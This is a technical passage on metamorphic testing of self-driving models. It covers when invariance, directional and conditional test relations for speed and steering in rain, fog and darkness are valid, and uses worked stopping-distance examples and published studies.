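Squared error also penalises driving too slowly as much as driving too fast. The safe single speed for both roads is 65 km/h, the lower of the two correct answers. A model trained to minimise squared error outputs that speed only if every case is wet.

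The same arithmetic applies to copied labels. Suppose a training set has three synthetic rain images labelled 82 km/h for every real one labelled 65 km/h, and the model cannot distinguish synthetic rain from real rain. The best prediction for a rain image is then 77.75 km/h, almost 13 km/h too fast. If the model can distinguish them, it can learn 82 km/h for the synthetic images and 65 km/h for the real ones, and the wrong labels do less harm. More realistic synthetic rain can therefore make a wrong speed label more damaging.

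*Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (Wang, Walters and Yu, 2022) proves a related result that does not depend on how common each version is. The paper measures how far the true function departs from a symmetry by the largest gap between the function's output and the output the symmetry would require. Any model that obeys the symmetry exactly must be wrong by at least half this gap for at least one input. For 82 and 65 km/h the gap is 17 km/h, so every invariant model is wrong by at least 8.5 km/h on at least one of the two roads.

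A similar bound applies to a model that is not strictly invariant but passes an invariance test. If the correct outputs differ by d and the model's outputs differ by at most ε, the model must be wrong by at least (d − ε)/2 on at least one of the two images. With a gap of 17 km/h and a tolerance of 5 km/h, a model that passes the test is wrong by at least 6 km/h on one of the images. Conversely, a model that is within 3 km/h of the correct speed on both images must slow down by at least 11 km/h, so it fails the test.

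The three researchers propose networks that are biased toward a symmetry but can depart from it. In their experiments on predicting the flow of smoke and of air jets, these networks were more accurate than both strictly symmetric networks and networks with no bias toward symmetry.

### Why rain is not a symmetry

The theorems assume that the changes form a group, meaning that any two can be combined into another change in the set and each has an inverse that undoes it. Rotations form a group, since a turn to the left undoes an equal turn to the right. Adding rain to a picture has no inverse, because the drops and haze hide details that no later step can recover with certainty. One dry picture also has many possible rainy versions. The theorems as stated therefore do not apply to rain.

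The bounds hold even when no group connects the images. For any collection of images that must all receive the same output, the weighted mean of the correct outputs is the single answer with the smallest average squared error. If the collection is the dry, wet and foggy versions of one scene, that smallest error is the variance of the correct speeds. The bound of (d − ε)/2 needs only two images and the correct output for each. Results about how to build a symmetry into a network's structure depend on the group, so they do not apply to collections without one.

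The 2023 theory assumes that each kind of input is as common in use as in training. If a model learned to drive at 80.3 km/h from data with 10 percent rain and was then used in a place with 50 percent rain, its root mean square error would be 10.9 km/h, compared with 8.5 km/h for the best invariant model there. Computing the bounds also requires knowing the correct speeds, which depend on assumptions about reaction time and friction. The 17 km/h in these examples illustrates the mechanism and is not a measurement of any real model's error.

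### Experiments with controllers that ignore the weather

Some experiments compare controllers that adapt to the conditions with controllers that cannot. *VLM-CASE* (2026) tests a safety envelope, a set of limits on a car's movements, in a task where the car ahead brakes. With fixed limits, the car succeeded in every run on a dry road, in 94 percent of runs on a wet road on a rainy night, and in 50 percent on snow. The failures were sideways errors, not collisions with the car ahead. Adapting the limits to the lower grip raised success on snow to 100 percent but left the wet night at 94 percent, because the main problem there was poor visibility. Adapting them to visibility removed the failures on the wet night but did not improve success on snow.

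The evidence in *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more mixed. The researchers used a physics simulator to train two driving policies, programs that choose the throttle, brake and steering. One was trained partly on wet roads and received information about the road surface and water depth. The other was trained only on dry roads without this information, so it could not adjust to a wet road in advance. The researchers measured danger by how hard a car would have had to brake to avoid a neighbouring vehicle, given the gap and the closing speed. They took the highest value from each drive and averaged these values.

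| Road | Policy | Reached its goal | Collided | Braking needed at the worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Informed about the road | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 m/s² |
| Dry | Not informed | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 m/s² |
| Wet | Informed about the road | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 m/s² |
| Wet | Not informed | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 m/s² |

On the wet road, the required braking fell for the informed policy and rose for the uninformed one. But the two policies reached their goals equally often and had similar collision rates, and the researchers call the result negative. They suggest that the informed policy had too little practice on wet roads. The policies also differed on the dry road, so information about the water cannot explain the whole gap. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than three times the braking that tyres could deliver on that wet surface, so both policies regularly got into situations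 that braking alone could not resolve.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a wrong speed label. That would require training the same model twice on the same synthetic rain, once with the fair-weather speeds and once with lower ones, and then measuring how fast each version drives on real wet roads. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) comes close to the last step. It tested a retrained model in a real car on wet roads, in glare and with raindrops on the windscreen. For successful runs, it reports how far the car strayed from its intended path and how much the steering jittered, but these measures don't show whether the car slowed down.

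## Limiting invariance to some of the outputs

An invariance relation that requires all of a driving model's outputs to stay the same when rain is added to an image is usually false, because the model may need to slow down. The simplest repair is to drop speed from the comparison and keep the outputs that rain should not affect. The tester can then require the model to steer along the same lane in both images but let it slow down in the rainy one.

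### Comparing selected outputs

Suppose a model returns several outputs for an image x, and let f_k(x) be one of them, such as the steering angle or the speed. The tester chooses a set K of outputs that the new conditions should leave unchanged and gives each its own tolerance ε_k. The repaired relation is

|f_k(x′) − f_k(x)| ≤ ε_k for every k in K

This relation compares the two outputs after projection onto K, which keeps the components in K and discards the rest. It needs separate tolerances for the components because they have different units. A difference of 5 is small for a speed in km/h but very large for a sideways position in metres.

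The relation is still valid for a scene only if the correct outputs satisfy it. If K includes steering but not speed, a car that slows from 82 to 65 km/h on a wet road can pass the test.

Removing an output from K only removes a requirement, so every model that passed the full relation also passes the restricted one. The car that stays at 82 km/h in the rain therefore still passes, and detecting it requires a separate relation.

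Excluding too many outputs from the invariance requirement can cause a test to miss real errors. A tester who had excluded steering as well as speed would have missed the 40-degree steering errors that Zhang and colleagues found in snow.

### Which outputs should stay the same

The right choice of K depends on the change that the tester makes. The table gives the usual answer for six outputs.

| Output | Rain | Darkness | Parked van that hides part of the road |
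|---|---|---|---|
| Lane geometry | Same where visible | Same where visible | Same where visible |
| Class and position of visible objects | Same | Same | Same |
| Steering | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | May change |
| Speed | May fall | May fall | May fall |
| Following gap | May grow | Same in seconds | Usually the same |
| Lateral gap | Usually the same | Usually the same | May grow |

Invariance is easiest to defend for lane geometry and visible objects, because they are facts about the scene. Rain, for example, does not change where a lane is or whether a vehicle is a lorry or a bus. It may justifiably lower a model's confidence in a detection, but the predicted class and position should stay the same.

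Testers need to determine which objects are visible independently of the model's output. If they excuse every object the model misses in fog by assuming that the fog hid it, no model can fail. A simulator can calculate which objects remain visible, and a person can judge this for edited photographs.

Speed belongs in K only when something other than grip or sight already keeps the car slow enough, such as a low speed limit.

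Whether the following gap should stay the same depends on the unit used to measure it. A two-second gap is 46 m at 82 km/h and 29 m at 52 km/h, the highest speed from which a car can stop within 30 m of sight on a dry road. A driver who slows from 82 to 52 km/h in the dark and stays two seconds behind the car ahead passes a test that requires the same gap in seconds, but fails one that requires the same gap in metres with a tolerance of 10 m. On a wet road, even the gap in seconds may have to grow, since the Highway Code recommends doubling it. A parked van does not normally affect the gap, but if a lorry ahead blocks the view, the driver can see past it by dropping back.

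The lateral gap is the space between the car and whatever it passes. Rain gives the car little reason to change this gap when passing a wall, but more reason when passing a cyclist, who may swerve around a puddle. A van that could hide a pedestrian is also a good reason to leave more room.

### A study with separate relations for speed and steering

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides its metamorphic relations by output. The researchers tested Interfuser, a driving system that combines cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In the CARLA driving simulator, they compared the original Interfuser with a version they had retrained on additional data.

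Five of the study's eleven relations require the car to slow down when day changes to night, sunny weather changes to rain, a pedestrian appears at the roadside, or the tester puts a vehicle or a pedestrian in front of the car. The other six require the car's steering to stay the same while it avoids an obstacle, even if the tester changes the car's speed, size or position, changes the obstacle's size or speed, or adds other road users.

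The researchers were looking for scenes in which retraining had changed how badly the car violated a relation. They measured the extent of each violation as a number E, with negative values for runs that satisfied the relation, and calculated

difference = |max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|

Rain and a pedestrian on a crossing were added to one scene. The original version slowed to a stop, so its violation counted as 0. The retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian, a violation of 1.14, so the difference between the two versions was also 1.14.

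The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find such scenes. It repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, developing one population of starting scenes and another of changes to them, and looks for pairs that produce a large difference. This kind of search needs a single measure of success, so they ran the speed relations and the steering relations separately.

Each method ran ten times, with a limit of 500 simulations per run. For the speed relations, the average difference was 1.55 with the new algorithm, 1.01 with a standard genetic algorithm and 1.11 with random search. The new algorithm took 7.4 hours on average, compared with about 9 for the others. The trends were similar for the steering relations.

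Differences above 0.2 occurred in 337 of 1,068 cases for speed, but only 75 of 1,555 for steering. Retraining may therefore have affected Interfuser's speed more than its steering. However, the two groups use different measures of violation. The algorithm also searches for extreme cases, so these are not rates for ordinary driving.

The simulator's behavior varies between runs, so the researchers repeated the runs that had raised an alarm and took the median. This removed 53 of the 412 alarms, which they report as a false-positive rate of 12.9 percent. That rate counts only false alarms caused by randomness in the simulator. An alarm caused by a false relation would recur on every repetition and count as genuine.

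Yousefizadeh and colleagues write that a violation confirms a safety-relevant problem. That follows only if the relation is true, and some of their steering relations are doubtful. They suggest changing the car's position, for example by starting it in a different lane, where it may need to steer differently or not at all to avoid the obstacle. A larger obstacle can also require more steering. A car that has to move 3 m sideways instead of 2 m over the same length of road needs about 50 percent more steering.

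Comparing two versions gives some protection against false relations. If both versions correctly steer further around a larger obstacle, the difference between their violations is close to zero. But if only the retrained version does so, the method counts the improvement as a degradation.

The study also does not test whether steering stays the same when the weather or the light changes, which is the central case for this repair. It uses rain and darkness only in the speed relations.

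### Steering in added rain

An older experiment does test this. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) mainly presents a tool that turns written traffic rules into tests, but it also compares three ways of adding rain to 942 road images. The researchers trained three networks to predict steering angles and counted a violation when the rain changed the predicted front-wheel angle by more than 1.39 degrees, or 20 degrees at the steering wheel under their assumed ratio of 14.4 to 1.

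| Source of the rain | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTest's method | 0.2% | 53.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepRoad's method | 1.2% | 57.4% | 0.1% |
| A newer image generator | 2.1% | 58.0% | 0.2% |

On ordinary images, the three networks were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 2.68 degrees for Epoch, 2.65 for VGG16 and 2.73 for ResNet101. The steering relation therefore revealed a weakness in VGG16 that the average error did not. Rain alone rarely justifies turning the steering wheel by 20 degrees, so most of these violations are probably real faults, though some may come from distortions in the generated images.

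The low figures for Epoch and ResNet101 are weaker evidence that these networks steer well. Their average error was nearly twice the tolerance, and a network that returned almost the same angle for every image would also pass the test. Deng and colleagues suspect that Epoch behaves somewhat like this. Across their other tests, it did well when the output should stay the same and badly when it should change, which they interpret as a tendency to make conservative predictions.

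### When the correct steering changes

Even when a car follows exactly the same path in the rain, its steering angle can change with its speed. In a bend, the front tyres of most cars slip sideways more than the rear ones, an effect called understeer, so the driver has to turn the wheel further at higher speed. For a steady bend of radius R, the angle of the front wheels in degrees is approximately

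δ = (180/π)(L/R) + Kᵤv²/(gR)

L is the distance between the front and rear axles, and Kᵤ, the understeer gradient, is the extra steering in degrees for each g of sideways acceleration. With L = 2.8 m, R = 200 m and Kᵤ = 3 degrees per g, the front wheels need 1.6 degrees at 82 km/h and 1.3 degrees at 65 km/h. The difference of 0.3 degrees, or about 4 degrees at the steering wheel, is well within the tolerance that Deng and colleagues used. Understeer therefore makes a steering relation false only if the tolerance is very tight.

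Moving out around a parked van has a larger effect. To shift the same car 1 m sideways over 30 m of road, the driver turns the front wheels by about 0.7 degrees one way and then the other. Over 20 m, the angle is 1.6 degrees. A test with a tolerance of 1.39 degrees passes the gentler move and fails the sharper one, although both may be correct.

Raising the tolerance to accept the sharper move would make the test very weak, because steering errors add up along the road. On a straight road, a constant error of 1.39 degrees carries this car 3.9 m sideways within 30 m, more than the width of a typical lane. A model that keeps receiving new images may correct the error in time, but a test on a single image cannot show whether it does. When the test adds an obstruction beside the car's path, it is better to leave steering and lateral position out of K.

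*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes a similar relation, in which a robot's trajectory should stay the same when the brightness changes slightly, or when the tester adds objects far from the one the robot is handling. As a safeguard, the added objects must not interfere with the task. A van outside the car's lane interferes with the driver's view, even though it looks like a non-interfering object.

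Snow causes a different problem by covering the lane markings. The lane has not moved, but the driver has to infer its position from kerbs, barriers and the tracks of other vehicles. If those tracks run to one side of the lane, following them may be the safest choice, which would change the correct steering.

Deng and colleagues erased the lane markings from 476 images and required driving models to steer as they had on the originals. Epoch and ResNet101 had no violations, while VGG16 had 76. The requirement is reasonable on a narrow road with clear edges, but on a wide road the markings may be the only evidence of where one lane ends and the next begins. The edited image then no longer determines a single correct steering angle.

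### Waypoints that combine path and speed

Steering and speed are easy to separate when a model outputs a number for each. Many current models instead output a trajectory, which is a series of timed positions called waypoints. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of models trained to go directly from sensor data to a driving plan, finds that trajectories have become the dominant output in this research.

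Suppose a model plans the same path at 82 km/h on a dry road and at 65 km/h on a wet one. After 4 seconds, the car would be 91 m along the path in the dry-road plan and 72 m along it in the wet-road plan, so the final waypoints are 19 m apart. With a waypoint every half second, the average distance between matching waypoints is 10.6 m. A relation that compares positions at equal times therefore still tests speed, even if the test was meant to exclude it.

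The solution is to compare positions after equal distances. If P(s) is the planned position after s metres of travel on the source image and P′(s) is the position on the follow-up image, the relation becomes

|P′(s) − P(s)| ≤ ε for every s from 0 to S

where S is the length of the shorter plan. In the example, the tester would compare the first 72 m and find no difference. This also shows the limit of the method. If the model plans to stop within 30 m in fog, the waypoints contain no information about the path beyond that point.

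The tester also has to turn the waypoints into a continuous path before reading off positions at equal distances. At 82 km/h, waypoints half a second apart are 11.4 m apart. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a straight line between two of them cuts the corner by 16 cm, compared with 10 cm at 65 km/h. The difference is small, and a smooth curve through the waypoints reduces it.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion for another purpose, to let one steering controller work with different kinds of plan. It fits a smooth curve to the timed waypoints and samples the curve at fixed distances. The paper also notes that timed waypoints are common in models developed on recorded drives. The three best methods in CARLA, where the model's own decisions determine what it sees next, instead output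 a target speed and a separate path that does not depend on time.

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) compares three versions of one planner whose output formats affect what a tester can compare. The first predicts eight waypoints a quarter of a second apart and uses them for both steering and speed. It sets its target speed from the distance between the third and fourth waypoints, which would be 5.7 m at 82 km/h and 4.5 m at 65 km/h. The second predicts 20 evenly spaced points along the road and selects a speed separately, so a tester can compare the points directly. The third predicts evenly spaced points for steering and timed waypoints for speed, so a path relation should use only the evenly spaced points.

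Some recent models that combine images with language also separate path and speed. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes a model with route waypoints for the path and timed waypoints for the speed. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) presents one that outputs a path, a list of future speeds and a written explanation of its reasoning. The planner in *AlignDrive* (2026) first selects a path and then decides how far along it the car should be at each moment. For all three, a tester can easily limit the invariance requirement to the path.

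Other models output the positions of the steering wheel, throttle and brake. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) uses equations of vehicle motion to convert such commands into waypoints. A tester could convert both sets of commands this way and measure the distance between the resulting paths.

Timing also matters when a tester records steering during a whole simulated drive. A bend 60 m ahead is 2.6 seconds away at 82 km/h and 3.3 seconds away at 65 km/h. If the tester compares steering angles at equal times, the faster car will be turning for 0.7 seconds while the slower one is still driving straight. Yousefizadeh and colleagues allow either matching by time or a more flexible alignment of the two recordings. For steering along a fixed road, matching by distance travelled avoids this mismatch.

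### Dividing the work between perception and planning

A defender of invariance tests can reply that the objection confuses perception with planning. Perception detects what is on the road, and the planner decides what to do about it. Since the road and the traffic are the same in rain, perception should output the same scene, and the planner should respond to the weather. On this view, invariance relations remain sound as long as the tester applies them to perception.

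The reply is correct about lanes and visible objects, but it cannot apply to everything that perception reports. Let p(x) be the full output of perception for image x, and let g be a planner that receives only this output, so the planned speed is g(p(x)). If x′ is a foggy version of x and p(x′) = p(x), then g(p(x′)) = g(p(x)), so the planner must choose the same speed in fog as in clear air.

When fog cuts the sight distance on an empty wet road from 60 to 30 m, the list of detected objects stays empty. A planner that receives only this list cannot distinguish a road that is clear for 60 m from one that is clear for 30 m and unknown beyond, although the highest speeds from which the car can stop within those distances are 65 and 43 km/h. To slow down correctly, the planner needs the perception system to report how much of the road is visible.

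Some of the missing information could come from other sources. A rain sensor on the windscreen can suggest that the road is slippery, and a clock can indicate that it is dark, but neither can locate the area hidden behind a parked van. To locate that area, the planner needs a map of which parts of the road the sensors can confirm are clear, and this map should change when the tester adds the van.

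A perception test should therefore require lanes and objects that are visible in both images to stay the same, but require the area reported as clear to shrink when fog or a van hides part of it. A test that checked only lanes and objects would pass a system that treated hidden road as empty. NHTSA suspects a related defect in Tesla's software.

The division is harder to apply to end-to-end models. Holtz and colleagues explain that traditional systems connect separate modules through compact, predefined interfaces, which can lose information. End-to-end models pass the planner a large set of learned features, numbers whose meaning nobody has specified in advance. In the design they built on, the planner works independently of additional tasks such as object detection. So even if a tester finds that the model detects the same objects in clear air and in fog, this does not show what information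 the planner has about visibility.

The tester also cannot require the features themselves to stay the same. Some of them may indicate that visibility has decreased, and training the model to make them identical in fog and clear air would remove the planner's visual evidence for slowing down.

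## Requiring a direction of change instead of equality

A car that ignores the rain still passes when the tester leaves speed out of an invariance relation. To catch it, the tester needs a directional relation, which requires an output to rise or to fall. If v₁ is the speed that a model predicts for the source image and v₂ is the speed it predicts for the follow-up image, the simplest version is

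v₂ < v₁

On a fast road in the rain, a car now passes if it slows from 82 to 65 km/h and fails if it stays at 82 km/h. The relation is valid only for scenes in which the weather change lowers the correct speed, so applying it to light cloud would create another false relation.

### From a traffic rule to an inequality

Deng and colleagues built RMT (rule-based metamorphic testing), a framework that lets testers write such relations in plain English. They posted it in 2020 and revised it in 2022. The tester types a two-part rule, for example that if the time changes to night, the car should slow down.

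A parser splits the rule into its "if" and "then" parts and works out the grammar of each. In the "if" part, it compares the nouns with a list of elements of a road scene, such as lanes, signs, pedestrians, weather and time of day. It accepts a match if a standard measure of similarity in meaning exceeds 0.75, so "person" counts as "pedestrian" with a score of 0.89. It then assigns the verb to one of three operations (add, remove or replace), so "changes into night" becomes an instruction to replace day with night.

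The parser searches the "then" part for a direction, a phrase such as "at least", a number, and any word that negates the rule. It uses these to build an inequality between the two predictions.

Slow down: v₁ > v₂

Slow down by at least 30%: (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ ≥ 0.3

Stay the same: |v₁ − v₂| ≤ δ

In the last formula, δ is a tolerance. The same formula also works for steering angles.

RMT then makes the follow-up images. To add a pedestrian, it pastes in a figure cut from another photograph. To remove lane markings or replace buildings with trees, it redraws the scene with a neural network that turns a labelled map into a picture. To change the weather or darken the scene, it translates the whole image into another style, as DeepRoad does. RMT runs the driving model on each pair of images and reports a violation wherever the inequality fails.

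Passing a "slow down" test means only that a driving model's second predicted speed was lower than its first. The model predicts each speed from a single picture, so no car brakes during the test.

### The night-time rule

The rule about night comes from German driving advice, which tells drivers to go more slowly in the dark because they cannot see as far ahead. Deng and colleagues tested it on 942 pairs of day and night images, using versions of Epoch, VGG16 and ResNet101 that predict speed. They then repeated the test, requiring larger reductions in predicted speed. The table shows how often each network failed.

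| Required reduction | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 68.8% | 26.8% |
| 20% | 99.4% | 86.8% | 43.5% |
| 30% | 99.4% | 92.5% | 62.4% |
| 40% | 99.5% | 94.3% | 73.1% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 78.6% |

These results are old and come from networks that are small by current standards, so they are not evidence about the cars now on the road. They do show that the directional relation can reveal differences between networks that average accuracy does not. The three networks had similar average errors in predicting speed on ordinary images, yet Epoch did far worse than the other two on the night-time rule. A network whose predictions changed at random would give a lower speed on about half of the night images. Epoch did so on only 7 percent, which suggests that it tended to predict higher speeds in the dark.

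The table also shows how much the verdict depends on the required reduction. VGG16 and ResNet101 look almost equally good when any reduction is enough. When the requirement is 10 percent, VGG16 fails more than twice as often, because many of its reductions were tiny. At 30 percent, all three networks fail on most of the images. Depending on the requirement chosen, a tester could report from the same predictions that ResNet101 usually handles darkness correctly or that it usually does not.

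The German advice gives no number, and the right reduction depends on how much of the road the headlights or street lamps reveal. RMT applied the same percentage to every image.

ResNet101 cut its predicted speed by half or more on 21 percent of the images, or about 200 of them. All of these cuts pass at every threshold in the table. Some may have been sensible responses to a dark road, and others reactions to distortions in the generated images.

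### Small reductions for a pedestrian

A similar rule requires the car to slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. On 532 image pairs, VGG16 failed in 8.6 percent of cases and ResNet101 in 12.8 percent. When the rule required a reduction of at least 10 percent, both failed in about 89 percent. Most of their passes under the first rule therefore came from reductions of less than 10 percent. A car travelling at 50 km/h that slows by so little still passes the pedestrian at more than 45 km/h.

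Ao and Pan (2021), in *SMET*, tested a similar relation on the same three network designs, but with different training data and images. They added a pedestrian to the road in 1,200 tests for each network, and the predicted speed failed to fall in 74 to 78 percent of them. The contrast with 8.6 percent for VGG16 suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on the training data and on how the tester makes the images.

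Ao and Pan also altered the buildings beside the road and required the predicted speed to change by no more than 1 m/s. The networks failed this test in 14 to 20 percent of cases. If a new façade can shift the speed by more than 1 m/s, some of the small reductions that pass a pedestrian test may have nothing to do with the pedestrian. Requiring a minimum reduction larger than these shifts would filter them out. This is a better basis for a threshold than a round percentage, but it only accounts for noise in the network and doesn't establish how much a driver should slow down.

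### Directional relations for whole drives

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applies directional relations to complete drives in a simulator. Its tool, CoCoMEGA, searches for pairs of a starting scene and a change that produce severe violations. Like the group's later comparison of two versions of Interfuser, it tests Interfuser in CARLA.

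CoCoMEGA has three output relations. For two matching moments, one from each drive, let v₁ be the speed in the original drive and v₂ the speed in the altered one. With θ as the chosen percentage, the size of the violation is

Decreasing: v₂ − (1 − θ)v₁

Increasing: (1 + θ)v₁ − v₂

Invariance: |v₂ − v₁| − θv₁

A positive value is a violation. The formulas also work for other outputs. For example, an increasing relation would suit a following gap that should grow in the rain. The experiments used only decreasing relations for speed and invariance relations for steering.

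A car may brake a little earlier in one drive than in the other, so CoCoMEGA first aligns the two recordings. It then keeps only the critical interval, the part of the drive when the change should matter. For a pedestrian, this is when the pedestrian is near enough to require a response. For rain or darkness, it is the whole drive. The final score is the average over this interval.

The speed relations required speed to fall by at least 20 percent at night, in rain, or when a pedestrian or another vehicle appeared. Each search method ran ten times with a budget of 200 simulations. CoCoMEGA found an average of 3.8 clearly different violations with scores of at least 1.0 per run, compared with 1.8 for a standard genetic algorithm and 2.1 for random search. No method found a change of weather that moved the steering by more than the permitted one degree. Three safety experts watched videos of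 the 50 most severe violations and rated their agreement that the cases involved safety risks on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 4.12 to 4.52.

These ratings support the relation for gross failures, such as a car that hardly slows for a pedestrian. They provide little evidence about the 20 percent threshold, because the experts did not rate a sample of cars that had slowed by 15 or 18 percent. Yousefizadeh and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier studies and adjusted them in a pilot experiment, rather than calculating them from grip or sight distance. The search can combine night, rain and a pedestrian in one test, but the required reduction is still 20 percent.

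Averaging the scores can also hide a failure to slow down. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h in dry weather, so the relation requires 40 km/h or less in the rain. If the car stays at 50 km/h for half of the wet drive and stands still for the other half, its scores are +10 and −40. The needless stop brings the average down to −15, so the car passes. Averaging only the positive scores would prevent this.

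### Directional tests since 2025

More recent tools use the same type of relation, though often on old models. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract relations from traffic rules. One of its relations adds a school bus with flashing hazard lights and requires the car to slow down. It tests systems including PilotNet, Epoch and networks based on VGG16 and ResNet101, which are simple predictors like those RMT tested. Yousefizadeh and colleagues evaluated Interfuser, which is closer to a complete driving system and was at the time among the best performers on CARLA's public leaderboard.

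*Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, November 2025) used directional relations to test the steering of three networks from the Udacity competition. In one relation, the tester moves the car in front from the centre of the picture to the left, and the model fails if it steers further left by more than a threshold. The model does not have to steer right to pass.

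The same idea gives a weaker relation for speed,

v₂ ≤ v₁ + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. It requires only that the car not speed up in the rain. This is true in far more scenes than a rule that the car must slow down, because it accepts a car that was already slow enough. It would catch a network like Epoch if the speeds it predicted in the dark were higher by more than the tolerance. However, it passes a car that ignores the rain, which is the fault that the directional relation was supposed to detect.

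Liu and colleagues also report that for one network, Chauffeur, the share of violations fell from 37.8 percent at a threshold of 0.01 to 0.4 percent at 0.2. Their threshold is a tolerance, so raising it makes the test more lenient, whereas raising RMT's minimum reduction makes the test stricter. In both studies, the reported failure rate depends largely on the threshold.

### Why direction alone is not enough

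The simplest directional relation requires only that a car drive slower in fog or rain than in clear weather. A car that slows from 82 to 81 km/h in dense fog passes, although on a wet road with 30 m of visibility it would need 87 m to stop. A car that stops on a fast road because of drizzle also passes, and would pass even if the test required a 50 percent reduction in speed. A car that drives at 40 km/h in both clear air and fog fails, although it could stop within the 30 m it can see.

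These errors all occur because the relation compares the model only with itself. On the road in the earlier example, the stopping speed is 82 km/h in the dry and 65 km/h in the wet. A model that drives at 120 km/h in the dry and 80 km/h in the wet is too fast in both conditions, but it passes a test that requires a 30 percent reduction. A model that drives at 60 km/h in both is slow enough but fails. A model can therefore improve its score by driving faster in good weather.

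Requiring a minimum speed reduction prevents a car from passing the test by slowing only 1 km/h, but no single percentage is right for every scene. The table shows how much a car must slow down to reach the stopping speed in four conditions, assuming a reaction time of 1 second.

| New conditions | Stopping speed | Reduction needed from 82 km/h | Reduction needed from 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road, 60 m of sight | 65 km/h | 21% | None |
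| Dry road, 30 m of sight | 52 km/h | 37% | 13% |
| Wet road, 30 m of sight | 43 km/h | 48% | 28% |
| Icy road, 60 m of sight | 36 km/h | 56% | 40% |

A test that requires a 30 percent reduction in speed fails the car that correctly slows from 82 to 65 km/h on the wet road. It also passes a car that slows to 57 km/h on a wet road in fog, even though the car needs 48 m to stop and can see only 30 m. The necessary reduction also depends on the car's initial speed, so the tester may need to attach a condition about that speed.

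### Limiting how much the car may slow down

To catch the car that halts in drizzle, the relation needs an upper limit as well:

a ≤ (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ ≤ b

Here a is the smallest acceptable reduction and b is the largest. RMT can express both limits. For example, a rule that the car should slow down by less than 50 percent becomes v₁ > v₂ and (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ ≤ 0.5. The tester can run it on the same images as a rule with a minimum. None of the seven rules Deng and colleagues proposed has an upper limit.

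The work on simulated drives also dropped the upper limit. Three of CoCoMEGA's relations, including the one for rain, require the speed to fall by between t1 and t2 percent, but the experiments required only a reduction of at least 20 percent. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, the same three relations require only that the speed decrease. Yet Yousefizadeh and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with a system that brakes hard for a vehicle far ahead, which they warn can cause discomfort, waste fuel and lead to rear-end collisions. Their speed relations cannot detect such braking, because a larger reduction always gives a better score.

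The risk of a rear-end collision depends on how much speed the car in front loses. If the driver behind brakes in exactly the same way but 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the loss of speed multiplied by 1.5 seconds. If the car in front slows from 82 to 65 km/h, the gap shrinks by about 7 m. If it stops, the gap would have to shrink by 34 m, so a driver following one second behind, at 23 m, would hit it. With full braking on a wet road, the collision would happen after 4.6 seconds, with the following car going 21 km/h faster.

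The stopping formula gives only the highest safe speed, so it cannot be used to set the upper limit b. The German road traffic regulations address the problem without giving a percentage. They prohibit drivers from obstructing traffic by driving slowly without good reason, and from braking hard in front of another vehicle without a compelling reason.

A band wide enough for all the conditions in the table would also be too permissive. Limits of 20 and 60 percent allow every correct reduction from 82 km/h, but they also allow a car to slow to only 65 km/h on ice, where it needs more than 180 m to stop. An upper limit can be a false requirement too, because stopping may be the correct response if mud covers the camera or the fog is too thick for the system to operate.

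The band also doesn't limit how suddenly the car slows down. A car that slows from 82 to 65 km/h over ten seconds gives the driver behind plenty of time to react, but one that does so in a second may not. A test on a pair of images gives both cars the same result, because each prediction is a single speed. In a simulator, the tester can record the deceleration and set a separate limit for it.

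## Attaching conditions to a relation

A relation that requires a car to slow down in fog fails a car that was already slow enough and passes one that slows too little. Another proposed repair is a conditional relation, which applies only when a stated condition holds. The condition can concern the scene, the state of the car or the severity of the change. For example, a tester might require a lower speed in rain only if the car was travelling faster than 65 km/h.

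### Relations as if-then statements

Every metamorphic relation already has an "if" part. *MR-Adopt* (2024), a tool that helps to produce follow-up inputs, defines a relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x, x′) ⟹ Rₒ(y, y′)

Here Rᵢ is the input relation and Rₒ is the output relation, with y and y′ as the outputs for x and x′. A conditional relation adds a requirement C to the left side, where q is the state of the car, such as its speed:

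Rᵢ(x, x′) and C(x, x′, q) ⟹ Rₒ(y, y′)

When C is false, the relation requires nothing, so the model neither passes nor fails. A tester who uses conditions should therefore report how many scenes met them. If no scenes did, the model will have no violations, but it will not have passed any test.

*GenMorph* (2023), a tool that generates relations for ordinary programs, aims for relations with no false alarms and as few missed faults as possible. A narrower condition removes false alarms but leaves more inputs untested, so it can miss more faults. *GenMorph* therefore produces several relations with different conditions, which can catch different faults. A tester of driving models could likewise use one relation for fast cars in fog and another for any car under light cloud.

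### How AutoMT matches relations to scenes

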